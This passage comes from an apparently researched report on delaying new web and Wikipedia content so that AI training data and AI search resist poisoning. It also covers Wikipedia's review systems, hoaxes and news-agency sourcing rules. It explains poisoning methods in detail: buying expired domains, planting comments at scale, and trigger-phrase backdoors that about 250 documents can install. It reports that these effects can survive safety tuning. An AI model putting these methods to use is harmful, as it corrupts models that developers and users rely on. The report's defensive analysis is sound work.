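| 7 days | 61.7% |
| 30 days | 70.1% |
| 90 days | 77.1% |
| 1 year | 86.6% |

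On these numbers, even a week's hold would miss 38% of the edits that somebody later undid. But many late reversions have nothing to do with bad content. In *Spike*, a discussion of the counts on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, one participant cites Wiktionary, where editors removed old links between language versions after a central database replaced them. Bugs in the calculation also create false matches. In a sample from English Wikipedia, half of the supposed reversions after 48 hours were not real.

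The same participant repeated the count using only edits since 2020 and a more reliable tag that the wiki software adds to reverted edits. The share undone within 48 hours rose to 70% for all wikis and 78% for Wikipedias alone. This tag is also biased, because the software looks back only about 15 edits and can miss old vandalism on a busy page.

A two-day hold on Wikipedia edits would catch about four in five of those that editors eventually undo. It may catch a higher share of the edits that were bad to begin with, since late reversions often reflect a change in norms or context. That is good protection for a two-day wait, though not quite as good as catching 90% in one day.

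### Has Wikimedia changed its snapshots?

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its snapshot system, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish a new type of export alongside the old one and stop the mid-month snapshots (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The stated purpose is to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old export (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*).

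The engineers don't discuss poisoning, a hold or a random copying order on these pages. Some related tasks are closed to the public, so they may have considered the problem elsewhere, but there is no public sign that Wikimedia has adopted a hold or a random order. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances per year, but a bad edit doesn't have to survive any longer to be copied.

The new exports draw on a stored record of page changes. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, called for publishing them with a delay of at most two days. Two days would be a sensible length for a hold, but the plan sets it as a limit on processing time. A processing delay protects training data only if someone applies the corrections that arrive during it.

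AI developers could impose a delay themselves without waiting for Wikimedia to act. Its exports include each article's history as well as its current text, so a developer could use the latest version that stood for at least two days. Heavily edited articles would need an exception because few of their versions last that long, but these articles also tend to have the most people watching them.

### Pages that change after the check

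A hold checks content once, before admitting it. Carlini and colleagues also studied an attack that this check can't stop, because the content is harmless at that point.

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then, some of the websites have shut down and their domain names have expired. Anybody can register an expired domain and put different content at the old addresses. This is called split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the developer see different things at the same address.

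*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that, for $60 a year, someone could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of images each. To find out whether people still downloaded from such lists, the researchers bought some expired domains, returned only error messages and logged the requests. They estimate that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

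The risk grows as a dataset ages, because more of the domains it links to expire and can be bought. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 list of celebrity photographs, were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for the English part of LAION's 2022 collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, someone could already have spent $1,000 to buy expired domains that hosted 0.1% of its images. A probation period therefore has to store the content itself, because recording only a page's address and fetching the page later would increase the risk.

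Where compilers can't share the stored content, Carlini and colleagues recommend using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes. The compiler records a hash of each image when collecting it. The developer's software recalculates the hash after downloading the image and discards the image if the two hashes don't match.

Rejecting files whose hash has changed stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards a lot of good data. The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of those images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a developer who enforced the check would have kept a third of the original dataset. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, and the hash can't distinguish that from an attack. Some hashes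 ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking the hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

Wikimedia's new exports also come with hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains. These let a developer confirm that the downloaded file is the one Wikimedia published, but a published file that contains a bad edit will still pass this check. A careful developer would want both a hold, which gives someone time to check the content, and a hash, which protects the content after it has been checked.

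### From Wikipedia to comment sections

Expired domains and scheduled snapshots are fairly narrow targets. Graf and colleagues wanted to know how much text a stranger could get into a corpus through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They split the journey into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(page passes the filters)

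= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in the Common Crawl archive. For the second step, the researchers replaced real comments with short planted texts in their own copies of the pages, so they posted nothing on live websites. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted texts. The last figure combines three filters in a row: 28.8% of the pages passed general rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality filter.

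If somebody tried to plant text in comments on 10,000 random pages, about 13 of those pages would carry it into the corpus. All of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the recent open corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues used, so comments could in principle reach about twice as many documents as come from Wikipedia.

The comparison overstates the risk from comments, however, because not all pages with comments let anyone post. In a separate count of pages with comment software, about 23% allowed posting without an account. If the same share applied here, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share, though an attacker could create accounts. Graf and colleagues also note that websites may have spam protection they couldn't see, and that other developers use different filters.

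Counting documents also understates Wikipedia's weight. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data in an earlier open corpus. With 6.5% of articles exposed, an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. Both this figure and the 0.13% are upper limits that assume an attacker tries every available page, which nobody could do unnoticed.

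Some kinds of third-party content never enter the archive. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million of its automated advertising slots and found no text from advertisers, because browsers load the advertisements separately from the page, so a developer would gain nothing from holding these advertisements back.

### What planted text does to a model

Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models by training small ones on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They tested the models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows results for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

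| Planted share of the training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted text clearly affected the base model even at one part in 100,000, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias at the highest dose, and the largest kept less than 15%. The text imitated a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the labels and made the text look more like an ordinary comment, the largest model showed no bias after tuning.

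These are shares of text, whereas the 0.13% is a share of documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words. If a typical page had 750 words, a comment would make up a twentieth of it, and 0.13% of documents would come to about 0.007% of the text. That is within the range that affected the base models, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach it. Trying one page in a hundred would give a share far below the lowest dose in the table.

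Instruction tuning can't be relied on to remove the effects of planted data, though. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on data of which 0.1% was planted, then trained them further in two rounds to be helpful and safe. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, including one that made models prefer certain products or false facts. The simplest attack, which made models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was planted. The fourth, an attempt to make models comply with harmful requests, failed.

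The two teams disagree about how well a planted preference survives. They used different planted texts and tuning data, and both trained much smaller models than the ones companies sell, so it's hard to know whose result would apply to a commercial system.

### Why small shares matter

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be the wrong measure of the risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave each one a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. About 250 poisoned documents were enough in every case, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

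Graf and colleagues' result at their lowest dose fits with this. Before tuning, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data raised the preference for the chosen company by 3 percentage points in their smallest model and by 11 in their largest. The largest model had trained on about 20 times as much text, so the same share meant about 20 times as much planted text. But larger models may simply learn more from each example, so this result is only suggestive.

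If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, a hold that catches 90% of bad content makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. If an attacker needs 250 planted items to survive, and editors are equally likely to catch each one, the attacker has to plant about 500 with Wikipedia's five-minute window, when half survive, and about 2,500 with the one-day hold, when 10% survive. Editors are also more likely to notice a pattern in 2,500 edits. These figures are only illustrative, because the 250 were whole documents, not edits within longer articles.

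Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker using comment sections would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. They think the attacker could do this with automated commenting.

The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors, not to false claims in general. A backdoor's trigger phrase is normally a string that appears nowhere else, so no other documents compete with the planted ones, as with an invented name in a data void. A model may need to see far more than 250 copies of a false claim about a well-known subject before it repeats the claim.

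### Waiting without a reviewer

The case for a hold depends on what happens while the content waits. On Wikipedia, editors read recent changes, undo the bad ones and leave a public record that software can match to the stored copy. Both the time to discover a falsehood and the time to pass on the finding are short, so a wait of a day or two is longer than the two combined for most bad edits. (How well Wikipedia's formal review systems work is a separate question.)

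Most of the web has no trusted version of a page to compare against and no trusted person who looks for malicious changes, as Carlini and colleagues point out for Common Crawl. Pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change is not a warning sign. If nobody reads the comments under a ten-year-old blog post, a malicious comment will still be there after a developer has held the page for a year. Delaying only new websites would miss the comment too, because the delay wouldn't apply to an old blog.

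Software could do some of the reviewing. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag new user text. The last idea is closest to a probation period. For example, a developer could accept a comment only if it appears in two crawls a month apart. This would exclude spam that the website's owner deleted between crawls. But it relies on the site's own moderation, so a comment planted on an unmoderated site would appear in both crawls and be accepted.

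A delay could also give a developer time to spot a campaign, since hundreds of thousands of comments that push the same claim should leave a pattern. Today's pipelines don't check for it. Graf and colleagues included a filter that removes duplicate documents, but it had no effect on whether the planted comments survived, presumably because the pages around them were all different. A useful filter would have to compare individual passages.

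Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which offers partial protection without a reviewer or a waiting period. When Graf and colleagues tried this on planted text, it removed almost all the artificial material. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but ordinary sentences claiming that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against backdoors that depend on odd strings, but it works poorly against plausible falsehoods, which would still need a human reviewer.

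For the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust content only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to plant it on many more sites. But like any test of corroboration, this would fail against a network that republishes its own articles, such as the one Tang and colleagues mapped, unless the developer could recognise the copies.

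## What has Wikipedia learned from reviewing edits and new articles?

Wikipedia's volunteers have held back some contributions for checking since 2008. Their experience suggests that a hold hides bad edits very well when there are plenty of reviewers. When reviewers are scarce, it delays good and bad edits alike, sometimes for months.

Wikipedia holds back new content in two main ways. German Wikipedia and some other language editions don't show newcomers' edits to ordinary readers until an experienced editor has approved them. English Wikipedia shows readers nearly everything straight away, but asks search engines not to index a new article until somebody has reviewed it or 90 days have passed.

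### How Flagged Revisions works

German Wikipedia uses Flagged Revisions, an extension to the site's software that the Wikimedia Foundation developed with its German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. The software divides editors into trusted and untrusted. The untrusted group includes everyone without an account, as well as people whose accounts are new or who have made very few edits.
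2. A trusted editor's change goes live at once, while an untrusted editor's change joins a queue.
3. Until someone reviews the change, readers see the last approved version of the article.
4. A volunteer with review rights approves the change, undoes it, or corrects it and publishes the result.
5. An editor with an account gains exemption automatically after passing a threshold, which each language edition sets for itself. German Wikipedia asks for at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments. People without accounts never qualify, however much they edit.

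This is a fairly gentle form of prepublication review, because readers get slightly old text instead of a blank page. But later edits build on earlier ones, so if a trusted editor updates an article while a stranger's edit is waiting for review, the update has to wait too, even if it is an expert's correction and the stranger only changed a spelling.

German Wikipedia applies the system across the whole encyclopedia. After a trial year, its editors voted 905 to 362 to keep it, with 33 abstentions. English Wikipedia's editors decided in 2009 that they didn't have enough people to do the same. They held polls and trials until 2017 and settled on a much smaller version called pending changes, which runs on the same software. Administrators switch it on page by page, mainly for articles that get a lot of vandalism but few edits overall. For busier articles they tend to use semi-protection, which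 stops new and unregistered users from editing.

Pending changes takes less reviewing because it puts reviewers where trouble has already appeared. Its weakness, as some editors complained at the time, is that an article gets protection only after people have vandalised it repeatedly. A page-by-page rule would not have stopped the Crabtree article, which was false from the start.

### What happened on 17 Wikipedias

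To find out what the full system does, Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions, from German and Russian to Interlingua, for a year before and a year after each one switched it on. They fitted this model to the monthly figures:

*Y* = each edition's own trend + β₁ × *on* + β₂ × *on* × *time* + error

Here *on* is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, β₁ is the immediate jump and β₂ is the change in the trend. The researchers measured each outcome in standard deviations within an edition, so that German Wikipedia's large numbers wouldn't outweigh those of the other editions. The study had no comparison group of editions without the system, but the editions adopted it at different times, which makes it less likely that some unrelated event explains the results.

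The main outcome was the number of bad edits visible to readers, meaning those that went live and that editors later undid. It fell by 1.27 standard deviations across all editors, by 1.78 for people without accounts, and by 1.76 for people making their first edit with an account. The fall was much smaller for returning editors with accounts, most of whose edits were probably exempt, and could be due to chance.

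These are very large effects, though the design of the system partly guarantees them. Ordinary readers never see an edit that a reviewer undoes in the queue, so any queue with working reviewers will lower the count. The result does show that reviewers weren't just approving edits and undoing them later. But the count leaves out any falsehood that a reviewer approved and nobody ever noticed.

Some supporters had also hoped that vandals might stop if their edits didn't appear publicly, but there was little sign of that. The proportion of edits that editors eventually undid didn't change noticeably for any group. The number of undone edits from people without accounts fell by 0.54 standard deviations, but the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The hold mostly hid bad edits and did little to discourage them, so an AI company that introduced one should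 probably expect people to keep submitting bad content.

#### Did newcomers leave?

The evidence is mixed but mostly reassuring on whether prepublication review drives away honest newcomers. This is the usual objection to such review, since newcomers like to see their work appear.

Edits from people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations when the system came in. The researchers say this result didn't survive their correction either, but they report a p-value of 0.003 and a threshold of 0.00625, so it should have passed. The drop therefore looks more solid than the paper's wording suggests. People making their first edit with an account showed no such drop, and the fall for all editors together was small enough to be due to chance.

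The researchers also checked whether nearly two million new editors came back for a second editing session within 60 days. Before the system existed, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits weren't published came back. Afterwards, the rate was about 2% lower, based on the model's estimate. This effect is tiny, but with that many people even a tiny effect is statistically detectable.

The study can't rule out moderate effects on overall activity. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an immediate jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

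When an edition switched the system on, the software sent old edits by untrusted users for review as well as new ones. In the first month, reviewers therefore faced a large backlog of past edits, and they undid many of them. A search company that applied a new hold to pages already in its index would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Why the system stopped spreading

Despite these results, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017. In *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in 67 documents, mostly long discussions among editors, and in interviews with seven people who had used the system or knew it well.

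Part of the opposition was about principle. Wikipedia had let almost anybody edit and undo almost anything, and now only some people's edits counted straight away. Many editors disliked this hierarchy, and some worried that reviewers would use their power to keep out changes they disagreed with.

Editors also disagreed about what approval meant. A Polish moderator said the software only required reviewers to check for obvious vandalism, but some demanded better writing or sourcing before approving anything. I think an English editor raised the most serious problem for AI systems, which is that most reviewers know little about the subject of the edits they review. They can spot an insult in an article about chemistry but not a wrong boiling point. If they approve the error, readers may trust it more because someone has supposedly checked it.

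Upkeep was also a problem. The contractors who built the software moved on, and one interviewee was the only person still maintaining the code. Indonesian Wikipedia voted in 2017 to switch to the page-by-page version, but the developers misunderstood the request and didn't make the change until 2021.

Little of this was based on evidence. The Foundation believed the system was hurting participation, but an interviewee who worked on its moderation tools couldn't find anyone with a figure to support that. Hungarian Wikipedia tested the idea in 2017 by turning the system off for a while to see if more newcomers stayed. Its administrators noticed no effect, which fits the finding from the 17 editions.

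The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different things. The earlier one measured what happened to bad edits and to contributors. It didn't measure the problems that came up repeatedly in the interviews, which were how much time reviewers spent, how out of date the approved articles became and who would maintain the software.

### Two hours or four weeks

The wait for review varies greatly between editions. Tran and colleagues collected the waiting times that 11 editions reported for pages with pending edits. The table gives the times for six of these editions, with hours converted to days where that is easier to read.

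| Wikipedia edition | Median wait | One in 20 waited longer than |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 173 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights when the researchers wrote their earlier paper, and Russian Wikipedia had 2,422. Russian Wikipedia therefore had about an eighth as many reviewers, and its median wait was about 160 times as long. Differences in the number of edits and in the rules must matter too, but a queue can also grow quickly once edits arrive faster than people review them.

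When edits wait four weeks for review, the article readers see may be four weeks out of date. That hardly matters for an article about a medieval king, but it's far too long for one about an election or an earthquake. Some smaller editions gave up on the delay and asked the developers to let them show the newest version by default, with a notice that nobody had reviewed it. Readers could then see current articles again, but they also saw vandalism that the delay had kept from them.

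The averages from the 17 editions hide this variation. It isn't surprising that newcomers don't mind much in an edition where most edits wait two hours, but the study doesn't show that they'd be as patient about a two-week wait.

### New articles and the 90-day rule

English Wikipedia reviews new articles separately. Anyone can read a new article as soon as it appears in the encyclopedia, but it also joins a queue for new page patrol, in which experienced volunteers decide whether it belongs there. According to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, a reviewer can mark the article as reviewed, add warnings about its problems, move it to a drafts area for more work or nominate it for deletion.

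While the article waits for review, the software adds a "noindex" tag to its page, a request for search engines to leave it out of their results. Editors debated this in 2012 in Wikipedia's request for comment on noindexing new articles. Some worried that Google was indexing unreviewed articles that might violate someone's copyright or defame a real person.

In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google* (2026), engineers explain that the tag appears only while an article is both unreviewed and less than 90 days old. Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing also says that articles older than 90 days are indexed by default. The new pages patrol page, however, says search engines don't index new pages until patrol, which wrongly suggests an open-ended hold. Search engines can immediately index articles by editors with autopatrolled status.

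The tag that keeps a new article out of Google disappears after 90 days, even if no reviewer has looked at the article. A spam article that goes unnoticed for that long therefore still gets into Google.

The hold gives some protection to AI search that relies on ordinary search indexes, although a search engine can ignore the tag. It probably gives none to training. The software adds the tag when somebody loads the page and doesn't store it in the database, so a developer who trains a model on Wikipedia's snapshots presumably never sees it.

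#### Should the hold have an end date?

In 2022 patrollers asked for the noindex tag to stay until somebody reviewed the article, however long that took. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki* contains the request and the argument that followed. The queue had 14,000 articles, and reviewers could no longer get to all of them within 90 days. According to one of the main patrollers, about 750 people had permission to review, but only half had ever used it and only about 100 did a significant amount of reviewing.

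The case for an open-ended hold was that people who write promotional articles want them to appear in Google, so an article that Google can't show is much less useful to them. If the hold expires, they only need to wait.

Opponents replied that a newcomer might have to wait a year for a good article to become properly public, and that nothing would stop the queue from growing. They thought expiry did limited harm, since patrollers usually delete vandalism and attack pages within days. One of them looked through the older unreviewed articles and found that other editors had already tidied up or tagged nearly all of them. People had often read an article without marking it as reviewed, the step that ends the hold.

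Another objection was that many websites republish Wikipedia's articles to earn money from advertising, and they can strip out the tag. A search engine might then treat the copy as the original. Any AI company that delays content would have a similar problem, because the held text may be available on many other sites that the rule doesn't cover.

The most interesting objection was that vandals could use a hold to hide existing articles. Editors can also place a noindex command by hand, and many articles share blocks of text called templates. If a vandal added the command to a popular template, it could remove every article that used the template from search engines. The 90-day limit existed partly to contain this, because the command has no effect on older articles. Volunteers wrote a software change to address the problem, but objections continued and they eventually declined the request.

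For an AI system, the equivalent would be false reports. If anyone can get a page held by complaining about it, some people will do so to block accurate pages they dislike.

#### The queue today

Patrollers got the queue down to 142 articles while people were still arguing about the request, but it later grew back into the thousands. Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* (2024) reports that a drive in October 2023 cut the queue from 11,626 articles to 7,609, but another drive in January 2024 started with 13,650. A counter on *New and in development*, a page by the Wikipedia editor Jengod, showed 11,527 on 13 June 2025.

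More recent lists cover single subjects. On 25 March 2026, Wikipedia's *NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603 unreviewed articles on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, including one from 6 September 2025. A month later, *NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026) listed 62 articles, including one from 1 July 2025. Those two articles were about 200 and 300 days old. They may have joined the queue after those dates, since drafts and old redirects can enter it long after their creation. But if they had been in the queue from the start, the hold on them had run out months earlier without a review.

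According to Wikipedia's guidance on new page review, an article may wait several months, and volunteers don't review articles in any particular order. Articles without obvious problems usually get reviewed sooner. That makes sense for volunteers with little time, but it means the doubtful articles, which are the reason for the hold, are more likely to reach day 90 unreviewed.

### When the hold ends and nobody notices

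A new article can stay out of search results even after a patroller approves it. Someone created "Nova Scotia Guard" on 1 July 2025, and a patroller approved it on 6 September, which should have ended the hold after 67 days. On 10 February 2026, after 224 days, the article was in DuckDuckGo's results but still not in Google's.

The engineers in the 2026 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator theorize that Google visits new articles too soon, often within minutes, and records the noindex tag. They think it then gives little weight to later signals that the page has changed, because search engines have good reasons not to keep rechecking millions of pages that once carried the tag.

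Google also wasn't fetching English Wikipedia's sitemap, a list of pages with the dates they last changed. An engineer submitted it by hand on 31 March 2026. Between 3 and 6 April, about 300,000 pages moved into Google's index. The engineers hadn't worked out how many were new articles the tag had delayed, so this doesn't prove they had found the cause.

The lesson for a probation period is that whoever imposes a hold should also be responsible for ending it. If one company's hold ends only when another company comes back to check, the actual wait may be much longer than the rule specifies, and even a short hold can do lasting damage to a legitimate page.

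### Tiers for accounts

Both systems depend on dividing users into trust tiers. On English Wikipedia, an account normally becomes autoconfirmed after four days and ten edits, and extended confirmed after 30 days and 500 edits. Each step lets the account edit pages that are closed to newer accounts. An administrator decides whether to grant higher permissions, such as autopatrolled or new page reviewer.

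The lowest of these tiers became more important in 2017, when English Wikipedia began a six-month trial that stopped accounts that were not yet autoconfirmed from creating articles directly in the encyclopedia. Newer users could still submit drafts for review. The Wikimedia Foundation had refused to allow a similar trial in 2011, but this time it provided researchers to study the effects. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that editors then voted to make the rule permanent, with 88.8% in favour.

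The trial's effect on newcomers was smaller than critics had feared. According to the *Post trial Research Report*, new accounts were as likely as before to make at least one edit, and they made as many edits on average. This and the results from Flagged Revisions suggest that most newcomers tolerate restrictions that affect only part of what they can do. But the 2024 paper by Tran and colleagues cites research showing that both good and bad contributions fell on wikis that began to require an account for any edit.

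The effect on reviewers is less clear. In the 2022 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, one leading patroller said the restriction had been extremely successful at first but was no longer having an effect. The steady return of the backlog supports the second claim. The restriction removed some work but shifted some to reviewing drafts. In June 2025 the counter on Jengod's page showed a wait of about five weeks for drafts, and some accepted drafts then go through new page patrol as well.

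As for the quality of new pages, the best clue about what such a rule can do comes from research on hoaxes.

### How long do hoaxes last?

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, examined 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. These were whole articles about things that didn't exist, such as Balboa Creole French, a language supposedly spoken on an island in California. The researchers measured how long after an article's patrol somebody flagged it.

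Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol. The total then rose slowly, to 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

A hoax that got through its first day had a 90% chance of surviving at least one more day, a 50% chance of surviving another month and an 18% chance of surviving another year. The longer it had lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving, which is the opposite of the assumption behind a simple probation period. Most articles are honest, so one that has stood for a month without complaint is probably sound. But if it is a hoax, surviving that month is mainly evidence that it's a convincing one.

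Most of the benefit of waiting comes early, as with the undone edits in Wikipedia's snapshots. Judging roughly from these numbers, holding new articles for an hour after patrol would keep out 90 of every 100 hoaxes. Extending the hold to a day would catch two more, and extending it to a month another four, but every genuine article would also wait a month.

This picture is probably too optimistic, for two reasons. First, it includes only hoaxes that somebody eventually found. When the researchers ran their detection software over Wikipedia's history, it found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been there for almost seven years. Second, patrol was much faster then. Patrollers dealt with 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, whereas some now wait for months. Before 2016, though, practically anyone could mark an article as patrolled, so some of that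 speed may have come from careless checking.

Most hoaxes that survived at least a week had few readers, with a median of three views a day. But 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each, and one about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", carried an official "good article" badge for about five years. An Aboriginal god invented in another hoax appeared in a nonfiction book as a real one. For an AI company, page views aren't a very good guide to the harm, because a model can learn from an article that hardly anyone read.

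#### Would an account rule have stopped them?

Kumar and colleagues compared the accounts that created different kinds of article, including failed and successful hoaxes. They counted a hoax as failed if patrollers caught it immediately, and as successful if it lasted at least a month and had at least five views a day.

| Kind of article | Created within an hour of registering |
|---|---|
| Failed hoaxes | 60% |
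| Successful hoaxes | 25% |
| Real articles that editors wrongly flagged as hoaxes | 25% |
| Other legitimate articles | about 3% |

A four-day wait for new accounts would have affected at least these shares. It would have left nearly all legitimate articles alone, which is very good for such a crude rule. But it works best against the hoaxes that patrollers were already catching, so its main benefit would have been to save them work. Three-quarters of the successful hoaxes came from accounts that were more than an hour old. The rule would also have affected a quarter of the honest authors whose articles looked suspicious. These figures come from a time when hoaxers had no reason to wait. Under a four-day rule, a patient hoaxer could register an account and write the article four days later.

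#### What gave the hoaxes away

The successful hoaxes looked like good articles, with a median length of 134 words, against 71 for legitimate articles, and almost as many links to other Wikipedia articles. For 24% of the hoaxes, the subject was first mentioned elsewhere on Wikipedia less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles. People without accounts had added 45% of these first mentions, against 19% for legitimate articles, and the researchers suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers. A simple test of corroboration would have counted those mentions in the hoax's favour.

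Kumar and colleagues asked paid volunteers to pick the hoax from pairs of articles, one real and one fake, without searching the web. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' software scored 86% on the same pairs. When it could use only the articles' appearance, its score dropped to 47%, no better than guessing, because the researchers had matched the pairs on appearance. Its advantage came from information outside the article, such as the history of the account that created it and how its subject fitted in with the rest of the encyclopedia.

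Software can look up an account's history much faster than a person can, which helps automated review. But this works because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, and a search company usually has no such record for an unfamiliar website.

### What could an AI company copy?

The easiest idea to borrow from Wikipedia is showing the last approved version of a page. When a page changes, an AI search service could keep using its existing copy until the new one passes its checks, so that users get a slightly old answer instead of none. That would help against a comment planted on an old article, but not with the Crabtree article or any other new page, because no earlier version exists. It would also suit questions about the day's news poorly.

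Developers of training data could go further with the Wikipedias that use Flagged Revisions by training on the last version of each article that a reviewer approved. To find those versions, they could match the article histories to the review records that Wikimedia publishes, which the 17-edition study used. This would leave out few edits on German Wikipedia, where most wait only hours for review, but on Ukrainian Wikipedia it would leave out months of good edits to some articles.

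An AI company would also have to decide what happens to unreviewed content when its probation period ends. Flagged Revisions keeps an edit waiting until someone reviews it, which amounts to a permanent ban if there are no reviewers. The noindex tag expires, so without reviewers it only delays a page. A sensible compromise might be to record why a page left probation and treat a reviewer's approval as stronger evidence than the passing of 90 days. Wikipedia's search rule doesn't make this distinction, so an approved article and one that nobody reviewed look the same to Google.

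Wikipedia's account tiers are harder to apply elsewhere than they seem. On German Wikipedia, a history of 300 edits is some evidence that an account is reliable, because other editors had the chance to review those edits, undo the bad ones and block the account. The same number of posts on a publishing platform that checks almost nothing isn't evidence of reliability. The accounts that got an invented imaging method into Doubao's answers had a posting history too. An AI company could still use such records, but somebody would have to check how many of the earlier posts were true.

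German Wikipedia's two-hour wait depends on thousands of volunteers who care about the encyclopedia, broadly agree on its rules and can repair a bad edit instead of just rejecting it. No software setting can supply these volunteers, and even English Wikipedia, with its enormous readership, has struggled to find enough people to look at each new article within three months.

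## How do newsrooms decide when a new claim is ready to publish?

Newsrooms usually hold a doubtful claim until somebody confirms it, however long that takes. English Wikipedia, by contrast, lets search engines index a new article after 90 days even if nobody has reviewed it. Reporters can also publish an unconfirmed claim and say who is making it. An AI search service could do both, but without the phone calls to sources that reporters rely on.

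### The rules at two news agencies

News agencies sell their stories to other outlets, so one agency's mistake can appear in many places at once. Two of the largest agencies publish their rules. The Associated Press (2024), or AP, has a long statement of values and principles, and Reuters' *Standards & Values* covers many of the same topics.

Reuters and AP both start with where a claim came from. Reuters considers its own reporter or camera at an event the best source on it, and tells staff not to use anything from the internet unless they can verify its origin. AP requires its journalists to vet online information and attribute it to the original source. Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* also bans quotes from social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown.

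Neither agency demands two sources for every claim. The rules are stricter for anonymous sources, because readers can't judge a source they can't identify. AP allows anonymous material only if the information is vital, can't be obtained any other way, and comes from a reliable source in a position to know. A manager must learn the source's identity and approve the material. AP also normally requires more than one source, and it tells reporters to hold the story while they look for another.

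The two agencies differ on when one source is enough.

| Question | Associated Press | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| How many anonymous sources does a story need? | More than one, as a rule | "Two or more sources are better than one" |
| When is one enough? | Rarely, when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that accuracy is not in question | Exceptionally, when a trusted source with direct knowledge gives credible information |
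| Who has to approve? | A news manager, for all anonymous material | Single-source stories go through a special authorisation procedure |
| Can an unchecked rumour run? | Staff must not spread rumours or unconfirmed reports on social media | Exceptionally, when a market is moving very fast and violently |

AP's exception depends partly on how detailed the information is, and Reuters' on whether the source knows it directly. Detail would be a poor test for an AI system because a chatbot can invent any amount of it, and the forged article about the Bondi Beach attack contained plenty of detail.

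Reuters' exception for markets makes sense because many of its readers trade. If a rumour is moving a share price, reporting that is accurate and useful to them, even if the rumour turns out to be false.

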